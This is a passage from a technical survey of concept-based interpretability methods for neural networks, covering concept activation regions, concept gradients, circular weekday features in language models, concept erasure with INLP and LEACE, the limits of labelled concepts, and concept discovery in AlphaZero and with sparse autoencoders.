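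A combination did not need to include every filter in the layer. In the fifth layer, segmentation was best with about 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification needed about 15 for scenes and up to 50 for most other categories. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still used a 16-filter version of Net2Vec as a baseline. A single filter could also respond to several concepts, such as one in the fifth layer that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

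These results support moving from single units to arbitrary directions. They do not show whether a concept needs more than one direction, because each combination is still a single vector of weights.

### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, describe a case where every single direction fails. A network that classifies tigers, zebras, lions and cows has to separate the four animals, but it has no need to put the two striped ones on the same side. Suppose it gives them these activations:

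tiger (1, 1), zebra (−1, −1), lion (1, −1), cow (−1, 1).

A linear prediction head can distinguish all four animals, for example with the tiger score z₁ + z₂ and the lion score z₁ − z₂. But the striped animals and the unstriped animals both have an average activation of (0, 0), so the mean difference is zero. No linear probe for stripes can classify more than three of the four correctly.

Crabbé and van der Schaar instead look at which examples are close by. They use a kernel κ(z, z′), a function that is large when two activations are close together, such as exp(−‖z − z′‖²). The concept density at a point z is

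ρ(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ κ(z, zᵢ₊) − (1/n) Σᵢ κ(z, zᵢ₋),

where zᵢ₊ and zᵢ₋ are the activations of the n examples with the concept and the n without it. With the four animals as examples, a new tiger photograph at (0.8, 0.9) has a density of 0.48 − 0.03 = 0.45. The positive value means that striped examples dominate its surroundings.

Calculating the density requires comparing an input with every example. To save time, Crabbé and van der Schaar train an SVM with the same kernel. Once trained, the SVM compares an input with only some of the examples. The concept activation region is the part of the latent space that this SVM classifies as having the concept. If the kernel depends only on distance, rotating or shifting the latent space does not change which inputs fall in the region.

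The TCAR score of a class is the share of its inputs whose activations lie in the concept's region. Unlike the TCAV score, it doesn't involve the prediction head. If the activations of most zebra images lie in the region for stripes, "zebra" has a high TCAR score even if stripes don't affect the head's prediction.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 species of birds. With 200 examples on each side, the regions identified concepts in new inputs more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially in deeper layers. In the penultimate layer, they also compared each class's scores with the share of its inputs that people had labelled as having the concept. These are the correlations:

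| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The comparison favours TCAR because an accurate TCAR score estimates this share, whereas TCAV measures whether more of the concept would raise the class score. For example, TCAV linked yellow wings to American crows, which are black. This could be due to a poor concept direction or a real quirk of the classifier.

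The choice of layer also matters. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that a linear head can separate only linear structures. In the four-animal example, a linear head cannot compute "striped" from the activations, even though a region detects stripes perfectly. Curved regions are therefore more relevant to earlier layers, where the rest of the network can still use a curved boundary.

### Concept gradients

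Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, extend TCAV's sensitivity to nonlinear probes. A linear probe s(z) has the same gradient everywhere, while a nonlinear probe's gradient ∇s(z) changes from one activation to the next. The smallest step that raises the probe's score by a small amount ε is

ε∇s(z) / ‖∇s(z)‖².

Taking the dot product with the gradient of the class score and dividing by ε gives the concept gradient:

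CG(z) = ∇s(z) · ∇g_k(z) / ‖∇s(z)‖².

The concept gradient estimates how much the class score rises per unit rise in the probe's score. In the four-animal example, the probe s(z) = z₁z₂ is 1 for the striped animals and −1 for the others, and its gradient is (z₂, z₁). The concept gradient is 1 for the tiger score at the tiger's activation, 1 for the zebra score (−z₁ − z₂) at the zebra's, and −1 for the lion score at the lion's. Stripes therefore count towards tigers and zebras and against lions. No single vector could give both positive results, because the tiger and zebra scores have opposite gradients.

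With a linear probe, the formula becomes w · ∇g_k(z) / ‖w‖², which has the same sign as the sensitivity along the separating normal and therefore the same weakness. In the three-dimensional example from the earlier sections, the concept gradient is (1 − 1.6)/1.64 ≈ −0.37, even though stripes raise the class score.

In a synthetic test, Bai and colleagues trained a network on a weighted sum of two concepts, each a sine function of one input, so they knew the true effects. The mean squared error was 0.0036 with concept gradients and at least 0.035 with concept activation vectors.

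They also used photographs of birds with 112 labelled attributes, such as the shape of the bill. For each photograph, they ranked the attributes by importance and measured what share of those the bird actually had ranked in the top 30. Concept gradients scored 98% on all three networks, compared with 61 to 73% for TCAV. However, a method can again score well by finding what is present in the image, whether or not the classifier uses it.

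Bai and colleagues computed these gradients for one attribute at a time. When they computed them for all 112 attributes together, the share fell to 31%. A joint calculation measures the effect of one concept while the others stay fixed, which can give odd results when concepts overlap. For example, if the output is x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁, then the output equals −9c₀ + 10c₁. The joint calculation therefore gives c₀ a strongly negative effect, although raising x₀ alone raises the output.

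### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts have a simple shape that needs two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. If day d has the number 0 for Monday, 1 for Tuesday and so on, an idealised version is

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

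Suppose an analyst labels examples of "Monday" and uses the other six days as the reference set. The mean difference points towards Monday, along (1, 0), and gives the days these scores:

| Day | Score along the "Monday" direction |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

The direction detects Mondays perfectly but does not distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. A different direction would separate those two but would not preserve the distances between other days. The calendar order also rules out a fixed vector for "two days later", because the step from Monday to Wednesday is almost opposite to the step from Thursday to Saturday (cosine −0.90). In the plane, "two days later" is a rotation by about 103°.

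Any set of points in a plane can be described by two coordinates, so Engels and colleagues needed a criterion to distinguish a two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, a representation of places might split into latitude and longitude, and a representation of dogs into one feature per breed. A circle doesn't split this way, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values. Real activations meet the criterion only approximately, so the researchers measured how reducible each feature is.

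They found the circles without labels, by grouping similar directions in sparse autoencoders. To test whether models use the circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle is not enough to do the task.

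To intervene on the circle, Engels and colleagues trained a circular probe, a linear map from the top five principal components of the activations to each day's point on the circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer scores almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day, so the plane carried most of the information about the day that the task needed. But the averaging also removed any copies of this information outside the plane, so the test does not show that the models normally use only the circle.

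Later work found that the circle has gaps. Engels and colleagues had observed that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, and had suggested that the circle represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) confirmed the shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a step of the same length outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

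Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days. When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, the activation moved towards the centre instead of along the circle. In their view, the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle. Representing them still requires a plane, but steering to a point between two days does not produce a meaningful intermediate time.

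It is also less certain now that models calculate with the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Feucht and colleagues found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to calculate.

### Finding a subspace by removing the concept

An analyst who does not know a concept's shape can remove it from the activations and see how many directions that takes. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*, originally to remove attributes such as gender from text representations. It works as follows:

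1. Train a linear probe for the concept and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Replace every activation z with z − (w · z)w, so that this probe can no longer read anything.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations, and repeat until a probe does no better than guessing.

The directions that INLP removes span the concept subspace. In the three-dimensional example, z₁ = t + n₁, z₂ = n₂ and z₃ = n₃, and the normal of the best separating plane points along (1, −0.8, 0). After INLP removes this direction, the striped and unstriped images still have different averages, and with normally distributed noise a new probe is 68% accurate, compared with 95% before. The second round removes (0.8, 1, 0), which leaves only z₃, so INLP deletes two dimensions even though stripes change only z₁.

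Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that needs only one step, in *LEACE*. It whitens the activations, removes every direction that covaries with the labels and reverses the whitening. For a concept that is either present or absent, the result is

r(z) = z − [w · (z − z̄) / (w · v)] v,

where v is the mean difference, w the best separating normal and z̄ the average activation. LEACE thus uses the separating normal to read how much of the concept is present, and subtracts it along the mean difference. In the example, the result is

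r(z) = (0.8z₂, z₂, z₃).

The first coordinate now contains only the part that z₂ predicts, which is unrelated to stripes. The mean squared change in the activations is 1.36, compared with 3 for the two rounds of INLP.

Belrose and colleagues prove that after this step the average activation is the same with and without the concept, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess on any convex loss, including those of logistic regression and SVMs. Among all linear maps with an added constant that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance. The guarantee holds exactly for the data used to compute the averages and covariances, and only approximately for new data.

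For a concept with k values, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions. If the average activations for the seven weekdays lie exactly in a plane, it removes just that plane. However, it cannot remove a concept that only a nonlinear probe can detect. In the four-animal example, the averages are already equal, so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged.

### Amnesic probing

Removal can also test whether a model uses the information a probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from the final activations of BERT, a language model with 768 dimensions per token. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the word at each position. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

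When the word was visible in the input, BERT predicted it correctly about 94% of the time. Removing information about coarse parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", meant removing 264 directions and lowered this accuracy to about 62%, whereas removing random directions lowered it only to about 90%. A probe could also tell with about 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing this information barely changed BERT's predictions. Across the properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property affected BERT's predictions.

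The comparison with random directions is essential for INLP. Removing grammatical relations between words meant removing almost all 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage, so little of the damage can be attributed to grammatical relations in particular. LEACE largely avoids this problem because it removes few dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove parts of speech from every layer of newer language models, the models' predictions became much worse, while removing random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

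### Can a flexible probe find any concept?

Regions and nonlinear probes can detect concepts that linear probes miss, but they may also compute concepts that the network itself did not. If an early layer preserves most of a photograph, a large enough probe can learn to recognise stripes from it. The probe's success would then show only that the layer's output still contains the information needed to recognise stripes. Bai and colleagues' nonlinear probes are close to this case because they are copies of the classifier with some layers retrained on the concept labels.

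Another example is a network that Crabbé and van der Schaar trained to predict deaths from prostate cancer. Doctors sort these cancers into five grades, and linear classifiers predicted the grades from the network's activations with 90 to 100% accuracy. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network discovered the grades. However, doctors calculate the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs, so the activations may simply have preserved those scores. Running the same test on an untrained network would help distinguish these explanations. Because the classifiers were linear, this objection applies to linear probes as well as flexible ones.

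Restricting the probe is a common way to keep it from learning to recognise the concept by itself. Schwalbe's definition of concept analysis requires a model that people can interpret or that adds little complexity. Control tasks can also reveal a probe that merely memorises labels. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a permutation test, and most of their classifiers did significantly better than chance. The test rules out luck, but a probe that had learned the concept by itself would also pass.

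Restricting probes too much can make them miss information that the network uses, because its later layers are nonlinear and can use information that a linear probe cannot read. Interventions better address the objection that a probe may have learned the concept by itself. The circular probe has only a few parameters, and moving an activation to another weekday's point changes the model's answer, which the probe's own learning could not explain. TCAR has no comparable test, since a region does not specify how to move an activation into it. A concept gradient supplies a local direction, so an analyst could follow it in small steps and check whether the output changes as predicted.

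## The need to name concepts in advance

A test for "striped" can show that a network represents stripes and responds to them, but it gives no information about a property that nobody thought to test. The main objection to labelled concepts builds on this limit:

1. A labelled method answers questions only about the concepts an analyst supplies.
2. Analysts supply concepts that people already have.
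3. A model may rely on other properties.
4. A list of confirmed concepts can therefore mislead people about how the model decides.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with two overlapping sets, M for what a machine knows and H for what people know. Labelled concepts come from H, so they can reveal only the overlap. Schut and colleagues think most interpretability research has tried to fit M into that overlap and has neglected the part of M outside it, where people could learn something new.

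The numerical example shows how a list of concepts can mislead even when every concept on it passes the test. The class score is z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and an analyst who tests the mean differences for "striped" and "grass" gets a TCAV score of 1 for both. If the analyst then reports that the network recognises this class by stripes and grass, the report omits the object's size, z₃, which contributes 24 to the variance of the class score, compared with 9.2 for the other two coordinates together.

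### How well the premises hold

Almost by definition, a labelled method can explain a network only in terms of the concepts supplied to it. Analysts supply concepts people already have, but this reflects how the method is used more than the method itself. Kim and colleagues let users define a concept with any set of examples, so a doctor could collect scans that look alike to her without having a word for what they share. In practice, the available data narrow the choice. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) observe in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that researchers choose their images almost entirely by which collections already have concept labels, and few large collections do.

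A property that a model relies on may be missing from the list of concepts because people left out a concept they have, or because they have no concept for it. The Othello network is an example of the first case, because it encoded "my piece" and "your piece" when researchers had first looked for black and white. A longer list can fix the first problem but not the second, and only experiments can show how common either is.

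A list of concepts can also mislead if the analyst claims too much from it. The claim that the network responds to stripes remains true whatever else the network uses. But saying that the network decides by stripes and grass implies that little else matters, which the two tests did not examine. Measures of completeness address that implication.

A related criticism is that choosing concepts in advance invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) write in *FACE* that TCAV's hand-collected examples introduce human bias, and that it is a mistake to assume a network relies on features that seem natural to people. But testing a labelled concept can produce a result that contradicts the analyst's expectations. Kim and colleagues, for instance, found no significant effect of "dotted" on the class "zebra"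 in one layer.

The analyst's choices are a more likely source of bias. Someone who expects stripes to matter will put "striped" on the list, and can try several layers and reference sets until the score is significant. Pfau and colleagues found that TCAV's original test often gives significant scores to concepts that seem irrelevant, which makes this easy. Analysts can guard against it by fixing the concepts, layer and reference set beforehand, including some concepts they expect to fail, and reporting every result. These precautions make the results more trustworthy, but concepts left off the list are still untested.

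### Choosing examples along with the name

Two analysts can choose the same concept, such as "chair", and still get different explanations if they use different photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this on a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained the network twice, once with 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 images from Pascal. Both datasets are part of Broden, the labelled collection made for Network Dissection.

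For one explanation method, they trained a logistic regression to predict the network's output from the labels of the objects in each image. These were the concepts with the largest weights for three of the scenes:

| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
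| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Some of the differences probably arise because the two collections do not label the same objects. If nobody has labelled ice rinks, the regression can only use other labelled objects that tend to appear in pictures of hockey arenas. The resulting explanation still looks complete, so the reader cannot tell from it that a better concept was unavailable.

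Network Dissection's labels were similarly unstable. Of 123 units labelled using both collections, 60 received very different labels. One unit was labelled a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. A unit can respond to several things, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from one collection usually fell below the method's threshold in the other.

For TCAV, they compared directions for 32 concepts labeled in both ADE20k and Pascal. The directions separated images with the concept from those without it reasonably well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal. Yet the average cosine between the two directions for the same concept was below 0.1. Of the five examples they list, "ceiling" had the highest cosine, at 0.27, and "rock" had a slightly negative one. They suspect that the directions differ because the collections differ in content.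 For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

The choice of collection may not explain the whole gap, since separating normals vary considerably even when only the random reference images change. Mean differences are more stable, so comparing them would show more clearly how much the collection matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to the network's training data and consider an explanation valid only for images like those used to produce it.

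### Concepts that are harder to read than the class

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet and the shower" suggests that the network first recognises the objects and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the objects should then be easier to recognise than the room. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on the activations of a ResNet18 and compared their performance with the scene network's performance on its classes. They used normalised average precision, which measures how well images with a given concept or class are ranked above the rest, corrected for how common that concept or class is.

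The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For photographs of birds, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts with the most weight in its explanation all scored lower: toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1% and screen door 9.6%. All ten scenes examined had at least one concept among their top five that scored lower than the scene itself.

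These results make it less likely that the network recognises bathrooms by detecting each of the listed objects. It may use tiles, lighting or layout instead, and the listed objects may merely occur in the same photographs. But Ramaswamy and colleagues go too far in calling learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation. A network that detects ten objects unreliably can still recognise a room well by combining the detections, because their errors partly cancel out. Removing the toilet from a photograph and measuring the change in the "bathroom" score would test more directly whether the network uses it.

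### How many concepts people can use

A longer list of concepts covers more of what a model might use, but people have to read it. Network Dissection and Net2Vec used 1,197 concepts, and a well-known concept bottleneck model for birds uses 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 online workers to find out how many concepts people can handle. Each worker saw ten photographs and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in each. Software turned the answers into scores for four scenes, and the worker guessed which scene the network had predicted. Another group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each scene.

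| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that workers recognised | Correct prediction of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the groups with concepts, the last column shows how often the network predicted the scene that scored highest based on the workers' own answers. Guessing would give 25%. The concepts did only slightly better than the example images, and the differences are small compared with the variation between workers (standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points).

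The workers could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and they knew how often each matched the network. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should contain no more than 32 concepts. This limit is approximate because there was no option between 32 and 64. The workers also knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

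The limit applies to what a person reads at one time. An analyst can test a thousand concepts and show only the ten with the largest effects, so a large vocabulary can still produce a short explanation. However, the ranking then determines what the reader sees, and the reader has to trust it.

### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

Image classifiers learn from categories that people defined, so it is not surprising that they represent human concepts. It is less obvious that AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, would do so, because it learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result, which a tree search uses to explore possible continuations. AlphaZero plays better than any human, so its network could plausibly encode knowledge about chess that people do not have.

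In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's neural network, leaving out its search. They defined each concept as a function that computes a value from the position, instead of collecting examples. Some functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation has separate terms for features such as king safety, mobility and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, including one for whether a player still has both bishops.

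They computed these values for positions from 100,000 human games. They then trained sparse linear probes, which use few entries of the activation, on up to 100,000 positions per concept. They repeated this for all 20 blocks of the network and for many stages of its training. They also trained probes on the raw board, on an untrained network and on random labels as controls.

Probes could read many human concepts from the trained network. They typically did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network. Accuracy often stayed low until about 32,000 training steps, then rose quickly. Within the trained network, it usually increased over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either select the move or compute "features outside our concept set". The probes cannot tell which, because they only detect concepts in the set.

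The match was also incomplete. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to predict as AlphaZero improved, then harder. The network may have developed a different concept of a threat, or encoded the same one in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

Even a method that relies on labels can reveal that a concept is missing, although a person has to study the probe's errors to find out which one. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score had the largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. The network's evaluation probably reflected the coming capture, while Stockfish's formula did not.

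In the preprint version, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the number and value of the pieces mattered most, and king safety and mobility became important much later. This resembles how people learn chess, but the result is a correlation, because the team did not alter the activations to see whether the evaluation changed.

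### Concepts from AlphaZero's search

Schut and colleagues looked for what the human concepts had missed. They first compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. In the network's 19th layer, activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the human ones. The raw board positions spanned almost equal numbers of dimensions, 728 and 730, so a greater variety of positions does not easily explain the difference. The extra dimensions suggest that the network represents something in AlphaZero's games that is absent from its representation of human games, though they do not necessarily correspond to concepts.

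To find candidate concepts, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, preferred different moves. For each position, they took the line of play that the search chose and several lines that it rejected. They then looked for a vector v with few non-zero entries that satisfied

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t,

where zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line and zₜ⁻ the one after t moves of a rejected line. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The vector is meant to represent whatever made the chosen line better. This is still a comparison of positive and negative examples, as with labelled concepts, but AlphaZero's search supplies the labels. The method can therefore find concepts that nobody has named.

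Two filters reduced the candidates. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. An earlier version of AlphaZero trained on positions that illustrated the concept, where it had rarely chosen the same moves as the later version, and then had to choose moves in new positions. For comparison, it also trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second tested whether a concept was novel by rebuilding its vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those in human games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

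The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports how four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, learned some of these concepts. Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's analysis, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

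| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. All four players improved, but the numbers are small and there was no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. Testing them on puzzles for concepts they had not studied would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

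It is also uncertain how new the concepts are. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's position, allowing a later queen sacrifice. Human players know this kind of provocation, but according to Schut and colleagues, the novelty lies in combining it with a sacrifice that brings a lasting advantage instead of an immediate win. They found that the discovered concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles of chess. The novelty filter compares activations from two sets of games, so it may count an idea as new when grandmasters know it but it rarely appears in games.

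The chess studies therefore give good evidence that a list of human concepts can be largely correct and still omit things a strong model has learned. The evidence that those things lie beyond existing human concepts is weaker. A conventional image classifier has less opportunity to learn such things, but it can still rely on textures or correlations that nobody would think to list.

### Adding more names

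One reply to the objection is that analysts can add concepts to the list at any time. A concept direction needs only a few dozen examples and no retraining, so an analyst who suspects that object size matters can test it within a day. When *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes the human effort of labelling as enormous, it is referring to concept bottleneck models, which usually need labels for every concept throughout the training data.

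Language models can reduce the work further by proposing hundreds of concepts for a class and labeling the examples. Sinha and Zhang report that some newer concept-based models use them this way, but still count these models as supervised because the concepts are specified in advance. A language model helps when people already have a concept but left it off the list, because it is likely to suggest things a particular analyst would have forgotten. But its suggestions come from what people have written and must be expressible in words. A generated list for chess would contain king safety and pawn structure, but probably not the plans that surprised the grandmasters.

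Longer lists of concepts also produce more false positives. With a thousand irrelevant concepts and a significance threshold of 5%, about 50 will pass by chance unless the analyst corrects for the number of tests. The concepts will also overlap more, which makes their individual effects harder to separate.

### Searching without a list

The other approach is to drop the predefined list of concepts and look for patterns in the activations. Clustering is the simplest way to do this. ACE, for example, might group patches of striped fur from images of one class, and TCAV can then measure the group's effect on the model's prediction of that class. Bhusal and colleagues note that ACE often introduces artefacts into its concepts.

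Matrix factorisation allows each activation to contain several concepts at once. If the rows of a matrix A are the activations of n images, non-negative matrix factorisation looks for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ UWᵀ,

with no negative entries in either. Each column of W is a candidate concept direction, and each row of U shows how much of every candidate one image contains. Since nothing can be negative, the method builds activations only by adding parts together. The analyst chooses the number of candidates in advance.

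A small reconstruction error does not guarantee that the candidates matter to the model, because the prediction head may depend heavily on a coordinate that varies little. Bhusal and colleagues demonstrated this with images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly. When they replaced the activations with reconstructions from CRAFT, a factorisation method, the network classified only 40% of the "train" images correctly. Their own method, FACE, kept all the predictions correct, partly because its training penalises any difference between the predictions from the original and reconstructed activations.

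Changing the objective also changed the explanation. For images of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked the fur on the body first. Concept discovery doesn't need a list of concepts in advance, but its results still depend on choices such as the objective.

Sparse autoencoders work with much larger sets of directions, often many more than the latent space has dimensions. An encoder computes a non-negative strength aᵢ for each direction dᵢ, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

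z ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ,

where b is a constant vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most of the strengths at zero. People or language models can then look at the inputs that activate each direction most strongly to guess its meaning.

Doumanoglou and colleagues search for pairs of directions, one for reading a concept and one for writing it, rather than starting from reconstruction. Their method learns linear detectors that sort the activations at individual image positions into overlapping clusters. The training loss encourages each position to belong to only a few clusters and penalises clusters that contain almost no positions or almost all of them. A detector's weight vector w is its reading direction.

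To get the writing direction, the method applies the covariance formula for the mean difference, with the detector's own score in place of a human label:

s = cov(z, w · z) / var(w · z).

The search also uses the prediction head. An extra loss term matches activations that leave the detectors undecided to uncertain predictions, so the method favours concepts that influence the output. Doumanoglou and colleagues report that the method recovers the true pairs in synthetic data, and that in real image models its directions often score substantially better on interpretability measures than those from principal component analysis (PCA) and matrix factorisation.

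In the numerical example, PCA discovers the directions along which the activations vary most. The first is (0, 0, 1), the object's size, which was missing from the analyst's list. The second is about (0.88, 0.48, 0), which lies 29° from the stripe direction and 22° from the grass direction. PCA has therefore found the missing property but merged stripes and grass, which the analyst could have specified separately with labels.

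### Putting names to what discovery finds

After the search, somebody has to work out what each direction means. In the numerical example, a person would compare photographs with high and low values of z₃ and might notice that the objects differ in size. In a real network, the photographs at one end may share several properties, and the observer will tend to pick a familiar one. Confirmation bias can therefore affect discovery as well, but at a later stage.

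Automatic naming can reintroduce the need for a predefined list of concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues name their detectors with Network Dissection, so a detector for a property missing from its annotations will get a poor score or the name of something similar. They acknowledge that gaps in the annotations may count against unsupervised methods and describe the procedure as a "best-effort approach". Their interpretability scores measure how well the detectors match annotated concepts, so a detector for a concept outside the annotations would lower them.

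The chess study avoided the need for names by teaching concepts through puzzles. Schut and colleagues say it is difficult to label their concepts without oversimplifying them, and describe one only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. They also calculated how the new concepts relate to labelled ones, and found that the concept in the bishop puzzle was strongly connected with "space", the amount of the board a player controls. Labelled directions helped to describe this concept, although they could not have been used to discover it. But teaching by example requires a learner who can recognise the pattern, and few fields have both an equivalent of a grandmaster and a reliable way to check the answers.

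### Comparisons on known concepts

Methods that use labels have a clear advantage over methods that don't when the goal is to find a concept that people can name. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many methods in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma 2 language models. Simple labelled directions, such as the mean difference, were best at detection, while prompting the model steered it better than any change to its activations. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

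In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders under conditions where they might be expected to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes that used autoencoder features beat ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding the autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary ones did not consistently improve results. The autoencoders also seemed useful for finding spurious correlations and faulty datasets, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

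These studies support collecting examples and computing a direction when an analyst wants to detect or steer a known concept. They provide much less evidence about unknown concepts, because a benchmark needs labels to score answers and can't credit a useful direction that nobody has labelled. A labelled method also receives examples of the concept being tested, whereas an autoencoder must already have found that concept among everything else in the activations.

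In a fairer test of discovery, researchers would plant a shortcut in a network's training data without telling the analysts, then compare how often the analysts find it with a list of concepts and with an autoencoder. This would measure how well each approach handles concepts missing from a list. It would still leave out concepts that no person has, since someone would have to think of the shortcut to plant it.

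## How much of the latent space labelled concepts cover

An analyst can measure how much a list of labelled concepts leaves out by trying to recover the activations, or the model's outputs, from the concept scores alone. The size of the unrecovered part depends heavily on what the analyst tries to recover, so the same list can look fairly complete on one measure and poor on another.

### Counting dimensions

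A set of k concept directions spans at most k dimensions, and exactly k if none of the directions is a linear combination of the others. Linear probes built on these directions give the same score to any two activations that differ only by a vector perpendicular to all k directions. The last block of ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions after pooling, so 100 labelled concepts span at most 5% of them. In the flattened layer, which has 100,352 dimensions, they span at most 0.1%.

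These percentages are a poor measure of importance, because activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, and the prediction head may not use many of them. A few well-chosen directions could therefore cover most of the variation that affects predictions.

A long list of concepts can also have more directions than the latent space has dimensions. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) notes that the normals of labelled concept classifiers need not be orthogonal, and that there may be too few or too many of them to form a basis. If there are too many, the scores can determine the whole activation, but the activation can then be written as a weighted sum of the concept vectors in infinitely many ways, so each concept's contribution is not uniquely defined.

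### Rebuilding an activation from its scores

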